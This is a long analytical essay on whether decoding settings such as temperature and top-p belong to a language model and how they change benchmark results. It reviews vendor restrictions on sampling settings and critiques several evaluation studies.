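A developer can also easily move a temperature from the decoding software into the network, although neither paper discusses this. In most language models, the last operation multiplies the network's internal numbers by a matrix of parameters to produce the logits. If the developer doubles every entry of that matrix, all the logits double, and the new network at T = 1 gives the same probabilities as the old one at T = 0.5. Harding and Sharadin would have to call these two different models, since they compute different logits, but no user could tell the two combinations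 of network and temperature apart.

They could answer that both networks have the same ability, because each does 1,664 steps at some temperature. That is a good answer for an evaluator who tries many temperatures. It doesn't help one who tests every network at T = 1 and credits the results to the parameters alone, because T = 1 means something different for each network.

### What every evaluation holds fixed

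Harding and Sharadin treat decoding as separate from the model. They apply a rule they call the fixed point perspective, under which a feature is part of the model to the extent that all evaluations hold it fixed. Since they published the rule in 2024, some developers have stopped letting users choose sampling settings. If all evaluations of a model then use the same settings, the rule could count decoding as part of that model.

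Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, restricted these settings in stages. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top-p but not both, and the company applied the same restriction to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and any request that sets top-k produces an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reject settings other than the defaults. In August the company removed all three settings from the main functions of its Python software. Its documentation still contains advice to use temperatures near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions and near 1 for creative work, which users of the newer models can't follow.

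Anthropic was not the first to do this. OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 for o1-preview, the reasoning model it released in September 2024. (A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers.)

Everyone who evaluates Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's own interface now uses a temperature of 1.0, so the fixed point rule seems to make that temperature part of the model. But the rule refers to all evaluations, and Anthropic's staff can presumably still run the network at any temperature. The rule also gives different results for closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures, so for that model temperature is a test condition. If Anthropic made the temperature adjustable again for Opus 4.7, it would stop being part of that model too, even though the network and its default behaviour had not changed.

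Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because they regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention. It would be stranger if the capabilities themselves moved with the boundary. Voudouris and colleagues object to some statistical methods on the grounds that a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were in the study. It seems just as odd for a capability to depend on what a company lets evaluators adjust. The fixed point rule is more convincing as advice on what the name "Claude Opus 4.7" should cover than as an account of where the model's capabilities lie.

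Even when users can't change the settings, the decoding procedure isn't completely fixed. A user can still draw a hundred answers from Opus 4.7 and take a majority vote. The company can also change the procedure. In 2025 Anthropic changed the default top-p of all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, so evaluators who had never touched the setting were from then on testing slightly different pairs of model and decoding procedure under the same model names. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from several models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as machine-written. On Sonnet 4.6 the watermark may be missing if the user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. This suggests that the software inserts it while choosing tokens, in which case the decoding procedure includes more than those three settings.

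Newer controls can matter as much as older ones. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off the model's reasoning, but they can adjust how much it reasons with a setting called effort. Effort defaults to medium, whereas in Claude Opus 5 it defaulted to high. An evaluator who compares the two models at their default settings will therefore run the older one at high effort and the newer one at medium. The fixed point rule would count temperature as part of Opus 5.5, but not effort.

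The route a request takes to the model also affects how its decoding settings are handled. OpenRouter passes users' requests on to models from many companies. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5, and it does the same for Opus 4.7. An evaluator who asks Anthropic directly for temperature 0 gets an error message. The same request through OpenRouter returns an answer, so the evaluator may report a result "at temperature 0" that was sampled at the default temperature.

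### Settings and training

Other developers let users change the settings but recommend particular values. DeepSeek advised users of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably at 0.6, and used a top-p of 0.95 in its own tests. For Qwen3 when it reasons before answering, Alibaba recommended a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, and warned users not to decode greedily. For Qwen3 without reasoning, it recommended a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Google left the temperature of Gemini 3 adjustable but strongly advised users to keep it at 1.0. All three companies warned that the wrong temperature could make a model repeat itself endlessly.

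One possible reason lies in how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, software samples answers from the network, a grader scores them, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that answers with high scores become more likely. What it tries to increase is

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | θ, T) r(y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, r(y) is the score of answer y, and π(y | θ, T) is the probability of drawing that answer at the training temperature T. The formula contains no term for performance at any other temperature. A fault that rarely shows up at the training temperature barely lowers the sum, so training may not remove it.

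Suppose that after each check of its work, a network has a 0.6 probability of checking again and a 0.4 probability of giving its answer. At T = 1, the chance of 20 more checks in a row is about 0.00004. The grader nearly always gets an answer to score, so training is unlikely to change these probabilities much. At T = 0.1, the chance of 20 more checks rises to 0.71, and under greedy decoding the network checks forever.

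Raising the temperature can expose a different fault. Suppose that each step has one good token and 10,000 equally unlikely bad ones, and that the total chance of picking a bad token at T = 1 is about 1 in 10,000. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has a 90% chance of containing no bad token at T = 1, but only a 12% chance at T = 1.2. Training at T = 1 could therefore produce a network that makes few mistakes at that temperature but fails at a slightly higher one.

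These numbers are invented, and a real model may be much less sensitive. If training makes the good tokens overwhelmingly likely, the model will succeed over a wide range of temperatures. The recommended settings may also differ from the ones used in training, since a developer may have tried several and chosen the best. The mechanism makes it plausible that a network depends on its training settings, but how much has to be tested for each model.

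Harding and Sharadin anticipate this kind of argument. They admit that it may seem strange to leave the tokenizer, and perhaps the temperature, outside the model when the network was trained with one particular tokenizer. They answer that a network doesn't always do best with the components it was trained with. They cite Mirchandani and colleagues, who improved language models' results on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual pattern puzzles, by changing how the text was cut into tokens. Training with a certain temperature is likewise a good reason to test a model at that temperature first, but it doesn't prove that the temperature is part of the model.

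### Endlessly many systems

If every change of settings creates a new system, a single set of weights (parameters) belongs to infinitely many systems, each with its own capabilities, because there are infinitely many temperatures. This is often harmless, since systems with similar settings behave almost alike. The A/B model succeeds in 40% of attempts at T = 1 and 39% at T = 0.9, a difference too small to justify separate names. But a small change in settings can also have a large effect. The same model always fails with top-p at 0.59 but succeeds in 40% of attempts with top-p at 0.61.

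The view has more trouble explaining why a test at one setting is evidence about another. We expect a model that does well at T = 1 to do about as well at T = 0.9 because the two systems contain the same network. That explanation assumes that the network itself has some property that both systems rely on. If only pairs of a model and a decoding procedure had capabilities, the similarity between the two systems would be a coincidence. Voudouris and colleagues avoid this problem because they hold that the glass has its own dispositions and the boxed glass has different ones. They say we shouldn't report one set as the other.

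Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raise a further objection. DeepSeek recommends a temperature for DeepSeek-R1, but people who run the model on their own computers can use any decoding procedure they can program. There is no special reason to treat any one pair of network and decoding procedure as "the" model. A regulator who wants to know whether the published weights could help someone build a weapon has to consider every pair that a misuser might try, and the most capable pair is the one that matters. The regulator is then back to asking, as Harding and Sharadin do, whether the network succeeds under any conditions. Even that question may be too narrow, because someone with the weights can also train the network further, which on Harding and Sharadin's account produces a new model.

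The best reply is that a capability claim can be relative to a deployment. Harding and Sharadin describe how to test such a claim. The evaluator chooses questions like those the system will receive in use, and states which conditions the deployment fixes and which can vary. Users of an ordinary web application can change only the prompt, and users of some customer-service systems can only pick questions from a menu. To test whether the model is trying to do the task, the evaluator considers only input changes that could occur in that deployment.

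An ability of this kind can exceed the general ability as well as fall short of it. In Harding and Sharadin's example, an auctioneer hires Kevin to judge only vases he has memorised. Kevin can do the job, though he couldn't recognise a forgery he had never seen. Similarly, a model that has memorised its answers may be able to serve customers who never ask anything new.

Relative claims also make the number of possible systems less of a problem, because evaluators need to assess only the deployments that someone uses or might use. For example, it is clear what someone means by "DeepSeek-R1 can solve these problems at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95" or "DeepSeek-R1 can solve them under some setting available to anyone who downloads it."

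The drawback is that a claim about a deployment can go out of date when the deployment changes, and outsiders may not notice. Harding and Sharadin complain that companies' secrecy about what they add to their models seriously hinders evaluation. Voudouris and colleagues recommend that all evaluations focus on the system users meet, and add that safety evaluations may also need to examine the base model more thoroughly. Outside evaluators can use Anthropic's interface to test Claude Opus 4.7 as users meet it, but they would need Anthropic's help to find out what the same network does at other temperatures.

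## The view that a capability is a feature of the whole output distribution

On the distribution view, a capability is a feature of a language model's output distribution, such as the total probability it gives to right answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defends a strong version of this view. It argues that ordinary software returns one output for each input, but a language model implements a conditional distribution p(y | x), the probability of every answer y given the input x. An evaluator who looks only at the greedy answer sees one point of this distribution and may miss both abilities and failures.

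The argument can be put in terms of the set S of all correct answers to a question. The network gives this set a total probability of

p(S | x) = Σ_{y in S} p(y | x)

while a decoding procedure has its own probability of producing an answer in S. In the A/B example the first is 0.4 and the second, under greedy decoding, is 0. A model that gives the right answer 0.6 and a single wrong one 0.4 shows the opposite problem, because greedy decoding always succeeds and hides the 40% of draws that fail.

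Joshi and colleagues are responding to Thinking Machines Lab, a company that wants to remove rounding differences so that the same prompt always returns identical text. They accept this goal for debugging and some kinds of training, but they prefer "distributional reproducibility" for evaluation, where repeated runs give the same answers with the same frequencies. The two goals are compatible, since a program with a fixed random seed can draw the same hundred samples every time, so their argument is really against judging a model by one greedy answer.

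### The experiments on emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. Joshi and colleagues claim that greedy decoding can make such abilities vanish. They gave open-weight models four or eight labelled examples, then had them label reviews and Reddit comments for sentiment or sarcasm. The texts came from BESSTIE, a collection in Australian, Indian and British English. Joshi and colleagues compared the greedy label with the most common label among 16 samples drawn at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Most models scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower with greedy decoding.

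The gain from voting depended on how much the samples disagreed. Disagreement was scored from 0 (all samples agree) to 1 (an even split between the labels). The gain was small for scores below 0.2 and above 0.8, and often reached 10 to 20 points for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Joshi and colleagues attribute the large gains to "hidden majority" questions, where most samples have the right label but the greedy answer is wrong.

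This comparison makes two changes at once, replacing greedy decoding with sampling and a single answer with a vote. In an example they invented, greedy decoding picks the wrong label, while a single sample is right with probability 0.6 and a vote among nine samples is right with probability 0.73. Sampling accounts for 60 of the 73 percentage points gained and voting for the other 13, so only the 60 points from sampling reflect the output distribution itself.

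Greedy decoding also can't miss the majority label if each label is a single token. It picks the most probable label, which stays the most probable at every temperature, so a vote among enough samples gives the same one. The two can differ only if the right label is split between several wordings, such as "sarcastic", "Sarcastic" and "yes", or if the model writes something before the label. Joshi and colleagues mention the wording of labels as a possible cause, but such splits would have to be very common to lower most models' scores by 8 to 22 points on a task with two or three labels.

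At the best settings, voting raised the scores of Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by about 6 points on sentiment and 13 on sarcasm, and those of the 70-billion-parameter version by about 5 and 10. Greedy decoding therefore lowered the smaller model's scores slightly more, which would make the improvement with size look larger, so the results don't show that greedy decoding hides emergence either.

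A second experiment used InstruSum, a set of news articles with instructions on how to summarise them. Joshi and colleagues compared the greedy summary with the best of eight samples, and counted a summary as a success if it was accurate and met the requirements for length, content and style. The success rate rose from 48% to 64% for Llama 3, from 49% to 68% for Mistral's Mixtral-8×22B, and from 30% to 35% for Microsoft's small Phi-2. But they picked the best sample using the same scores that defined success, including a comparison with a summary written by a person. A user has no such summary, so the gain reflects both what the model can write and the extra information used to select the best sample.

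### The experiments on reasoning

To test reasoning, Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and SVAMP, and yes/no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts. They sampled up to 32 worked solutions per question, again at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and merged similar partial solutions into a graph that branches where the reasoning diverges. Greedy decoding follows one path through this graph. They call a wrong greedy answer a collapsed failure if at least one sampled path is right, and a right greedy answer a brittle success if fewer than 30% of the samples are right.

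| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 samples right | Collapsed failures | Brittle successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 31% | 29% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62% | 73% | 26% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct | 64% | 72% | 21% | 37% |

Joshi and colleagues interpret a collapsed failure as a problem that the model is able to solve. One right answer among 16 is weak evidence of this, especially on yes/no questions, where flipping a coin would give at least one right answer in 16 tries more than 99.99% of the time. Brittle successes are better evidence for the distribution view, because identifying them involves comparing the greedy answer with the frequency of right answers. They would mean that a single greedy run often makes a model look more reliable than it is.

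However, these numbers are probably not measurements. The table's caption describes them as "simulated", and they are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 33% of the questions wrong under greedy decoding. If 31% of these errors were collapsed failures, sampling could have added only about 10 points, but the reported gain is 15. Averaging over three tests may explain some of the difference. The sentiment results have similar problems. The graph of accuracy against the number of samples has "Placeholder" in its caption, and the text about it suggests a gain of 20 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while the gain given elsewhere in the paper is 6 points.

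The experiments therefore add little to the argument. The A/B example already proves that a greedy answer can misrepresent the distribution, and these figures are too unreliable to show how often or how badly this happens in real models. Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the experiments would prove. They place a model's competence in p(y | x), which does not depend on the decoding procedure, but call emergence a property of the "model-decoder pair".

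### Reading probabilities without choosing an answer

An evaluator can measure part of the distribution without decoding. To find the probability of a particular answer, the evaluator appends it to the prompt and runs the network once on the combined text. The network outputs logits at every position, so the evaluator can use them to calculate the probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the end-of-text token, and multiply these probabilities.

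Linguists can test a model's grasp of grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "the dogs near the house bark" and "the dogs near the house barks". The result doesn't depend on whether the model can handle questions about grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) argues against replacing such measurements with prompting.

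The method works best when there is only one correct string. The karate problem has many, including "4", "four" and "He can miss four classes". The evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every correct string, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 strings of 200 tokens, far too many to check.

Comparing a few candidates instead can give the wrong result. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.5 on the correct answer, spread evenly over ten wordings, and 0.2 on a wrong answer that has only one wording. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.05, so the wrong answer scores four times as high as any of them, even though the model is more likely to produce the correct answer when sampled. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1. Evaluators can correct for length by averaging the log probabilities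 of the tokens, but this average is no longer the probability of the answer.

Written reasoning makes this harder still. The probability of a final answer a is a sum over every chain of reasoning r that could come before it:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

If the evaluator appends "4" directly to the question, they measure the probability that the model answers 4 without reasoning first, which may be much lower than the probability after reasoning. As a practical compromise, the evaluator can sample some chains of reasoning and measure the probability of the answer after each one, but this again requires a decoding procedure for the reasoning.

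The evaluator can also sample whole answers and count how many are correct. If the true success rate is 0.4, a hundred samples give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05, however many ways the correct answer can be worded. Sampling is a poor way to study rare answers, because an answer with a probability of 0.001 needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Calculating its probability directly takes one run, which is useful for memorised passages that a model seldom reproduces.

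Sampling measures the output distribution only if the software draws at T = 1 without truncation. The settings that Joshi and colleagues used would lower the A/B model's success rate from 0.40 to 0.36.

### Is temperature 1 special?

The notation p(y | x) omits the temperature, although the probabilities depend on it. The usual choice is T = 1, and the best reason for it comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. For each token in the text, the training software computes a penalty of −log p(token | preceding text), with p taken at T = 1. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one word and 30% with another, a perfectly fitted network gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and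 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, which no longer match the frequencies.

This makes T = 1 special for predicting text, but text contains mistakes. If the 30% are people repeating a common misconception, the fitted network repeats it in 30% of draws at T = 1 and in 16% at T = 0.5. At the lower temperature, the network models what people write less accurately but answers correctly more often. A success rate at T = 1 therefore partly measures how often people get the question right.

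Training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, changes the probabilities at T = 1, so they no longer estimate how often each continuation occurs in text. If a developer trained the model on answers sampled at T = 0.8, there is more reason to treat T = 0.8 as special than T = 1.

The temperature that reproduces the distribution pretraining fitted to text also depends on the scale of the logits. If a developer doubles the final matrix of a pretrained network, as in the earlier example, that temperature changes from 1 to 2. One can't determine it from the parameters without also knowing how the network was trained.

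The logits alone therefore define a family of distributions, one for each temperature. Saying that the A/B model's capability is 0.40 assumes a particular decoding setting without stating it.

A defender of the distribution view can reply that T = 1 is only a conventional unit of description, like the metre for length. Someone who knows every next-token probability at T = 1, after every possible beginning, can calculate the output distribution at any other temperature and under any truncation. On this reply, the capability is a feature of the whole family of distributions across decoding settings, which the T = 1 probabilities fully describe.

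This is a good reply, but it applies only to the full set of token probabilities. It doesn't justify reporting a single success rate at T = 1, or even the probabilities of all the final answers. Compare the A/B model with another that answers in one token and gives the right answer 0.4 and each of six wrong answers 0.1. At T = 1 the two models give every answer the same probability, but they have very different success rates at other settings:

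| Model | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B model | 0 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One-token model | 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When it uses the full set of token probabilities, the distribution view is close to Harding and Sharadin's, which identifies the model with the function from tokens to logits. But Harding and Sharadin ask whether any setting makes the model reliable. Greedy decoding does so for the one-token model, while no temperature does so for the A/B model. The distribution view would instead report each row of the table as it stands.

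### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that every score presupposes a theory of what it measures, usually an unstated one. Averaging the results over all questions, as most evaluators do, treats each question as equally informative about the model. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, so it can assign different abilities to two models with the same average. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state and defend the theory they use, though they don't think any one theory is always best.

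They illustrate what such a theory might look like for AI with this equation:

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

The observed score φ_i on question i is the model's underlying capability θ_i on that question, plus shifts due to the wording x_i, to settings h such as temperature, and to the context c, plus random error ε_i. This treats temperature as a disturbance that moves the score away from a true value. To find that value, an evaluator has to decide at which temperature the shift r(h) is zero. The A/B scores of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.45 are equally consistent with a capability of 0.40 and shifts of −0.09, 0 and +0.05, or a capability of 0.45 and shifts of −0.14, −0.05 and 0.

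Jo and Wilson face the same difficulty with wording, and handle it by assuming that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. It is less clear what a natural range of temperatures would be. An evaluator could use the temperatures that users choose, but the capability would then change whenever users' choices changed.

The equation also wrongly gives each temperature the same effect on every question. Raising T from 1 to 2 adds 5 percentage points to the success rate in the A/B example, but subtracts 5 on a question where the right token starts with a probability of 0.6 and its only rival with 0.4. A separate shift for each question, r_i(h), would fit both cases, but the evaluator would still have to choose the temperature at which the shift is zero.

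## How much temperature changes average success on a single attempt

Changing the temperature can raise a model's success rate on some benchmark questions and lower it on others. In 2024 Renze and Guven measured how much the average success rate changes. They made two multiple-choice exams, of 1,000 and 100 questions, from ten published tests of science, mathematics, law, medicine, logic and English. Nine models took the small exam, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Only GPT-3.5 took the large one. The models reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

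Renze and Guven found no statistically significant change in accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on the large exam, they used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether question scores rank higher at some of the eleven temperatures than at others. The result was H = 10.439 with 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.403). If temperature made no difference, chance alone would produce rank differences at least this large about 40% of the time. Accuracy was just as stable under four other prompts, although the wording of the answers grew more varied as the temperature rose. Renze and Guven therefore recommended T = 0 for problem solving, since it makes results easier to reproduce without measurably reducing accuracy.

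### Questions that change while the average stays the same

Two of the ten tests in the large exam were exceptions. On LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, p was below 0.001, and on SAT-Math, from the college admission test, it was 0.019. With ten tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the SAT-Math result alone would be weak evidence, but the LSAT-AR result is too strong to dismiss this way. Follow-up comparisons traced both differences to T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none. From T = 0.1 upwards, its results on each question were more mixed, but the average over all questions stayed about the same.

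An example with two questions shows how this can happen. Suppose each question has one right answer and one wrong one, and at T = 1 a model answers the first correctly with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model always gets the first question right and the second wrong. The average success rate is 0.5 in both cases and at every temperature in between, because the two success rates always add up to 1.

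The cancellation depends on the mix of questions. If both questions had a success rate of 0.7, greedy decoding would raise the average from 0.7 to 1, and if both had a rate of 0.3, it would lower the average to 0. A low temperature raises the average when the model's preferred answers are mostly right and lowers it when they are mostly wrong. If an exam average stays the same across temperatures, that means only that the gains and losses balanced on that exam's questions.

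The Kruskal-Wallis test can detect such changes because it compares ranks rather than average scores. For example, a model that samples might be right 20% of the time on each of ten five-option questions. Under greedy decoding, it might always get two right and the other eight wrong, which also averages 20%. But eight of the ten greedy scores are lower than every sampled score, so the greedy group has a much lower average rank. Something like this may have happened on LSAT-AR. The test can also miss such a change, as in the two-question example, where the average ranks under greedy decoding and sampling are equal.

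### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect

A p-value of 0.403 means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a small one. The question scores in this experiment clustered near 0 and 1, so their standard deviation was nearly 0.5. If an evaluator tested two temperatures on separate sets of 100 such questions, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a real loss of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error would still be about 2 points, as large as many of the gaps between competing models.

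Renze and Guven used the same questions at every temperature, so they could have compared each question with itself, which is far more sensitive. They instead used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from unrelated questions. The results on the small exam suggest that this made the test much too likely to miss a real effect. Seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, and a p-value that high should occur only one time in twenty if temperature has no effect and the test's assumptions hold. Renze and Guven report that most models' accuracy fell gradually as the temperature rose, though not significantly. A paired test, or a confidence interval for the difference between T = 0 and T = 1, would better indicate whether this fall was real and how large it could be.

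### Mathematics and code

Song and colleagues found much larger differences on other kinds of task. They compared greedy decoding with the average score of 16 to 128 samples per question, drawn at T = 1 without truncation. The table gives the greedy score first and the sampled score second for five of their seven main models.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) |
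|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 83.2 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

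On multiple choice, scores under greedy decoding and sampling differed by less than 3 points for every model, which agrees with Renze and Guven. On programming, all seven models scored lower with sampling, by 5.5 to 26.7 points. This was enough to change rankings. Llama-3-8B scored 10 points higher than Yi-1.5-6B on programming with greedy decoding but 4 points lower with sampling.

Song and colleagues attribute the stability of multiple-choice scores to the small range of possible answers. The length of the text can't fully explain this stability, because the models also reasoned in words before they answered the multiple-choice questions. A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still choose the right letter, but one wrong token can stop a program from working.

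More recent models show much smaller effects, although the tests differ too. Li, Su and Lyu (2026) tested how well models understand whole software projects in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*. The model searched and read a project's files on its own to work out a value missing from a test of the software, often by tracing the code across several files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66.98% of 2,492 tasks at T = 0 and 67.98% at T = 1.

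That is a net gain of 25 tasks. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many tasks changed in each direction. If the model gained 140 tasks and lost 115, chance would be a plausible explanation, but if it gained 30 and lost 5, chance would be unlikely. Accuracy didn't fall on any of the seven software projects, so T = 1 is at least unlikely to do this model much harm on tasks of this kind.

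In *QuantEval*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on finance tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points on 660 knowledge questions and 0.8 points on 855 questions that required calculation. Each model also wrote 60 trading programs, and the share that ran without failing was up to 1.7 points lower at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, a difference of about one program.

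These changes are well within Kang and colleagues' margins of error, which are about 3 points for most of the question scores and about 12 points for the programming scores. Some of the numbers are also odd. All three models' programming scores fell by almost exactly the same amount at each step, which is surprisingly regular for a test with 60 tasks. Claude's knowledge score at T = 0 is 86.4% in the temperature comparison but 86.0% in the main results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that temperature had no large effect than for any exact figure.

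Neither result contradicts Song and colleagues. In the software projects, Claude had to supply one value, which is closer to answering a short question than to writing a program. Kang and colleagues asked for programs, but they went no higher than T = 0.7 and used a top-p of 0.95, while Song and colleagues sampled at T = 1 from the full vocabulary. Stronger models may also be less affected by temperature, as GPT-4-Turbo's smaller drop on programming suggests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test current models on the same programming problems under both sets of settings.

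### Open-ended writing

AlpacaEval is the exception in Song and colleagues' results. It consists of general requests, and another model judges whether each answer is better than a reference answer. Six of the seven models did slightly better with sampling than with greedy decoding, by at most 2.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the requests are fairly easy and half of them ask for information. Arena-Hard is also open-ended, but more than half of its requests involve writing or fixing code, and six of the seven models did better on it with greedy decoding. The kind of text the model has to write therefore seems to matter more than whether the task is open-ended.

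Results on longer texts agree with those on AlpacaEval. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for writing and tested it on 1,000 requests, from literature to legal and business documents. It scored higher at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 than at lower ones, and top-p made less difference. But they had trained the model by reinforcement learning on answers sampled at T = 1, so it may have done best close to the temperature at which it learned. Running the same test on a model with different training would help show whether the task itself favours these temperatures.

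*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) is a wider comparison of 12 open-weight models on six abilities, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9 with top-p at 0.9. For medium and large models, the creativity of short stories peaked at about T = 1.3 and then declined. This result is based on only 84 test items and on the judgments of GPT-3.5, which also judged two of the other abilities.

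Translation did best near T = 0. This may be partly because the scoring measured how closely the wording matched a reference translation. Higher temperatures produce more varied wording, and a good translation loses points for using different words. The same applies to summaries, which Li and colleagues also scored by their overlap with a reference. It doesn't apply to code, because programs written in different ways can pass the same tests.

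### Higher temperatures and smaller models

The results so far mostly concern temperatures up to 1. Above that, accuracy eventually falls on almost every task, but the temperature at which it falls varies. GPT-3.5's accuracy reached zero at around T = 1.6. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B did poorly on arithmetic and programming at T = 1.5 but still did relatively well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

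Li, Sleem and colleagues found that smaller models were much more sensitive to temperature. For each group of models, the table gives the largest relative difference between results at the best and worst temperatures for any one model. These differences can exceed 100%, but they include results at temperatures as high as 1.9, so they are weak evidence about the range below 1.

| Ability | Small (1–4 billion parameters) | Medium (6–13 billion) | Large (40–80 billion) |
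|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Summarising | 154% | 89% | 4% |

The decline was often sudden. On instruction following, performance changed little up to T = 1. It then dropped sharply between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models and between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium models, and more mildly between 1.6 and 1.9 for large models. Li and colleagues call the point of sharp decline the mutation temperature. Before that point, a higher temperature didn't always hurt performance, and medium and large models did slightly better at causal reasoning at T = 1.3.

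Li and colleagues also tested three models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, at temperatures up to 4. They concluded that the mutation temperature rises with model size and is above 2 for large models. This is hard to reconcile with the drop they report between 1.6 and 1.9, and with their statement elsewhere that they found no specific mutation temperature for large models. They also tested only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from differences in design and training. The broader pattern is better supported because it appears across all 12 models, but these are mostly models from 2023 and 2024, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The three models' best temperatures hardly changed when Li and colleagues repeated the tests at higher precision.

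Song and colleagues' results are mixed on whether larger models lose less when sampled at T = 1 instead of decoded greedily. In the Qwen2 family, arithmetic scores fell by 55% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 42% for the 1.5 billion model and 14% for the 7 billion model. Programming scores fell by 61%, 45% and 29%. In the Yi-1.5 family, the loss on arithmetic grew with size instead, from 2% at 6 billion parameters to 4% at 34 billion. Size may therefore matter most among very small models.

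Some of this sensitivity concerns the form of the answer rather than its content. Li and colleagues built a program that predicts which ability a prompt requires and sets the temperature accordingly. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.196 at T = 1 to 0.500. The answer is always yes or no, so random guessing would also score about 0.5. At T = 1 the model probably failed to give a valid answer most of the time, and the better temperature brought it up to the level of guessing. The same program raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by less than one percentage point and left Mixtral's unchanged.

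## Whether temperature changes which problems a model can solve at all

A change in temperature that hardly affects a model's average score on one attempt (pass@1) can greatly affect its chance of solving a problem at least once in a hundred attempts (pass@100). Chen and colleagues saw this in Codex in 2021. For a 679-million-parameter version, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures make the samples more varied.

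*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) found a similar result in a separate test of Codex. The best temperatures were 0.0 and 0.2 for one attempt, and 0.6 and 0.8 for ten or a hundred. The combination of prompt and temperature that did best on one attempt lost 43 percentage points at pass@100, though part of that loss may be due to the prompt. But *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that T = 0.8 lowered the pass@100 of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, so a higher temperature doesn't always help with many attempts.

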